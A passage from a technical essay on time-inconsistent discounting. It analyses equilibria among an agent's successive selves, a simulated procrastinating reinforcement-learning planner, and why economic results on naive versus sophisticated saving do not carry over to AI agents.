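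The borrowed theorem concerns one fixed standard of evaluation, so it doesn't cover selves that disagree. Everitt and colleagues don't use Theorem 19, which covers that case.

### Two equilibria for the agent that waits forever

The original waiting problem has no last step. The rewards keep growing, and the naive agent never stops to collect one.

A sophisticated self bases its decision on what the next self will do. If the next self will stop, waiting brings a slightly larger reward. If the next self will wait, any later reward comes too late to count, so the present self should stop. In any equilibrium, the selves must therefore alternate between stopping and waiting. This leaves exactly two possibilities:

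| Equilibrium policy | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at odd-numbered steps | Self 1 stops | 1/2 |
| Stop at even-numbered steps | Self 1 waits, self 2 stops | 2/3 |

Both also appear if one cuts the problem off at step N, as in the proof of Theorem 19. The last self always stops, so the agent gets 1/2 if N is odd and 2/3 if N is even. The answer keeps alternating as N grows, and nothing determines which is right when there is no last step.

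Lattimore and Hutter say that the equilibrium is unique if no self gives any two policies the same value. But removing ties does not solve the problem here. If each self gives later steps tiny positive weights that shrink quickly, instead of zero, it has a strict preference between any two stopping dates, yet both equilibria remain.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should choose the better equilibrium by waiting, since it moves first. That works only if the second self keeps to the choice. If the second self can also choose between equilibria, it will prefer the one in which it waits and the third self stops, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. The third self and every self after it can reason the same way. The agent then waits forever, as the naive agent does, although each self correctly understands how the others would behave in the equilibrium it has chosen. Their paper doesn't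 take the example this far.

A sophisticated agent therefore needs a way to choose an equilibrium that its later selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter see this problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights. An agent that can modify itself could adopt such weights, or install a policy that stops at step 2.

### Procrastination in simulation

Naive planners can procrastinate in simulation too. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) adds different discount functions to AIXIjs, a web-based simulator for reinforcement-learning agents. The agent has a correct model of its environment, so learning doesn't affect the results. At each step it makes a new plan by sampling possible futures, then takes the plan's first action.

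At each step, the agent can either take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which arrives only if it chooses the second option six times in a row. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earns 792 and always working towards the large one earns 33,000. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as time-inconsistent if it differed from the agent's plan from one step earlier.

| Discounting | Behaviour | Time-inconsistent actions |
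|---|---|---|
| Geometric, factor 0.4 or less | Takes the small reward | 0 |
| Geometric, factor 0.6 or more | Works towards the large reward | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Takes the small reward, always planning to start work at the next step | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, ten other values of κ from 1 to 3 | Keeps to one choice | 0 |
| Power | Takes the small reward for about 100 steps, then gradually switches to the large one | 0 |

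The power-discounting agent earned 15,412. Its behaviour changed as it aged, but it followed its own plans, as Lattimore and Hutter's theory predicts. At κ = 1.8 the hyperbolic agent procrastinated for the whole run.

The value of κ is hard to interpret. Lamont and colleagues report that the agent became far-sighted when κ was above 1.8, but in their formula, which gives a reward n steps away a weight of 1/(1 + κn), a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted. By that formula, an agent with a κ of 1.8 should start work immediately, because the large reward is then worth 1,000/10, or 100, while taking the reward of 4 first and starting one step later is worth about 89. The software may have used a different formula, or the sampling may have distorted the agent's choices.

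The experiment shows a planning program procrastinating, but doesn't confirm the theory's predictions about when procrastination occurs. It also doesn't test the equilibrium results, because the agent never takes its later changes of plan into account.

### Can one set of preferences explain an equilibrium?

A sophisticated agent may behave in a way that no single list of discount weights can explain. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 22 shows this with an environment that starts with an idle step and a coin toss. After heads, the agent faces the three-path example. After tails, it faces the same choices, except that (1, 3, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0). The self that acts after the toss has weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the next self has weights of 3 and 1.

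After heads, the agent stops and takes 4, as before. After tails, the later self no longer wants to abandon the plan, because it values (1, 1, 0) at 3 and (1, 1, 3) at 6, so the earlier self can continue and get 9 instead of 8. To make the same choices, an agent with one list of weights would have to prefer (4, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 3) after heads and the reverse after tails.

The published proof doesn't cover an agent that values the two paths equally and breaks the tie differently in each case. Raising the reward for stopping after tails from 4 to 4.1 fixes this. The sophisticated agent still continues, since stopping is worth only 8.2, but no single list of weights can now produce both choices unless every reward after the coin toss has a weight of zero.

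The theorem does not carry over to utility functions, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. For any equilibrium, there is therefore a single utility function that reproduces it, even if no list of weights can. That utility function may have little to do with what any of the selves originally wanted.

Economists have also studied when such a function exists within a narrower class. *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1973) examines when sophisticated planning matches ordinary utility maximisation. Selden and Wei give two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated planners to choose the same plan, and for one unchanging utility function to represent it.

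### An equilibrium that is worse for every self

Even a unique equilibrium can be a bad one. In *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, Zhang (2023) constructs a problem in which a person chooses a number between −1 and 1 at every moment and tries to minimise a cost. The only equilibrium is to choose 0 throughout, which gives every self a cost of 0. But a policy that switches between 1 and −1 over shorter and shorter intervals gives every self before the final moment a negative cost, which is −1/32 for the first self.

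The conflict in Zhang's problem arises because the cost depends on how present and later choices combine, not because of discounting. The warning therefore also applies to problems without changing weights.

In discrete time, the last self to choose always does the best it can, so no other policy can improve its result. Zhang notes that all the earlier selves can still do worse than they would under another policy. The three-step waiting problem, which he doesn't use, is an example. In its only equilibrium, self 1 takes 1/2 and the later selves get nothing. If self 1 waited and self 2 stopped, both would value the result at 2/3, and self 3 would be no worse off.

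Zhang compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who don't trust each other both end up worse off. He argues that one person's selves have no reason to play so uncooperatively. But in the waiting problem, self 2 has a reason to break the agreement, since it prefers to wait for 3/4. Self 1 can rely on the better policy only if it can bind self 2 or change self 2's preferences. If self 1 makes self 2 keep self 1's weights for steps 1 and 2, self 2 will stop and self 1 will get its 2/3.

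Naive planning can have the same defect. In another of Zhang's examples, a different policy would cost every self before the end one sixth less than the naive policy does.

### Why the results about saving do not transfer

Tyson traces the debate about equilibria among selves to Pollak's 1968 criticism of Strotz's exponential shortcut for consistent planners. According to Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism. Marín-Solano and Navas (2009), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules for Time-Inconsistent Investors*, credit Pollak with the right solution for both naive and sophisticated planners when utility is the logarithm of consumption.

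A three-period version shows why the two types then behave alike. The first self has a stock w and consumes a share m of it. The second self consumes a share n of what remains, and the third consumes the rest. If the first self gives the three periods weights of 1, d₂ and d₃, its value is

log(mw) + d₂ · log(n(1 − m)w) + d₃ · log((1 − n)(1 − m)w).

The logarithm turns products into sums, so this equals log m + (d₂ + d₃) · log(1 − m) plus terms that don't contain m. The best share is therefore

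m = 1 / (1 + d₂ + d₃),

whatever the second self does. The naive planner predicts n wrongly, but n does not affect the choice of m.

The formula also shows that Strotz's shortcut was wrong because it leaves out how much the planner cares about later dates. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, the first self should consume about 53% of the stock. The shortcut uses an exponential function with the same initial drop, so the weights become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the first self would consume about 57%.

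For other utility functions, which planner saves more depends on θ, the parameter that Groneck and colleagues use for resistance to uneven consumption. In their model, consuming c gives a utility of c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), or log c when θ is 1. The following figures use their formulas for a person who gives all later consumption half the weight of present consumption, over three periods:

| θ | Naive person saves in period one | Sophisticated person saves in period one |
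|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 58.9% |

The sophisticated person knows that the second self will spend too much of the savings too soon, which makes the savings less useful to the first self. Whether this makes an extra unit of savings more or less valuable depends on θ. When θ is above 1, an extra unit becomes more valuable, because dividing the savings badly leaves a greater need for it. When θ is below 1, it becomes less valuable, and the first self prefers to consume more now.

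This result depends on each self consuming a share of the stock that doesn't vary with the stock's size. Groneck and colleagues show that the result fails when people face borrowing limits or the usual kind of uncertainty about wages. How much the first self saves then affects the share the second self consumes, which gives a sophisticated person another reason to save more or less.

Results about investment are similarly limited. Marín-Solano and Navas find that discounting doesn't affect how people divide their wealth between safe and risky assets with some common utility functions, including the logarithm, but does with others. Hamaguchi and Tse (2024), in *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, study an investor who is evaluated at regular intervals and takes risks to avoid losses. In their model, sophistication can lead the investor to borrow too much to invest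 when things are going badly.

An AI agent choosing between the three paths has no stock to divide and no θ. The saving result also assumes that only the discount weights change and that every self values consumption in the same way.

Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility has a stock of 100, and its weights for the later periods add up to 1. Both the naive and the sophisticated versions save 50. If the second self will first spend 10 on something the first self doesn't value, the naive agent still saves 50, but the sophisticated one saves 55 to make up part of the loss. If the second self will instead keep 30 for consumption and spend the rest on what the first self doesn't value, the sophisticated agent saves only 30. So at θ = 1, where Pollak's naive and sophisticated planners save the same amount, foresight can raise or lower an agent's saving, depending on what its successor will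 want.
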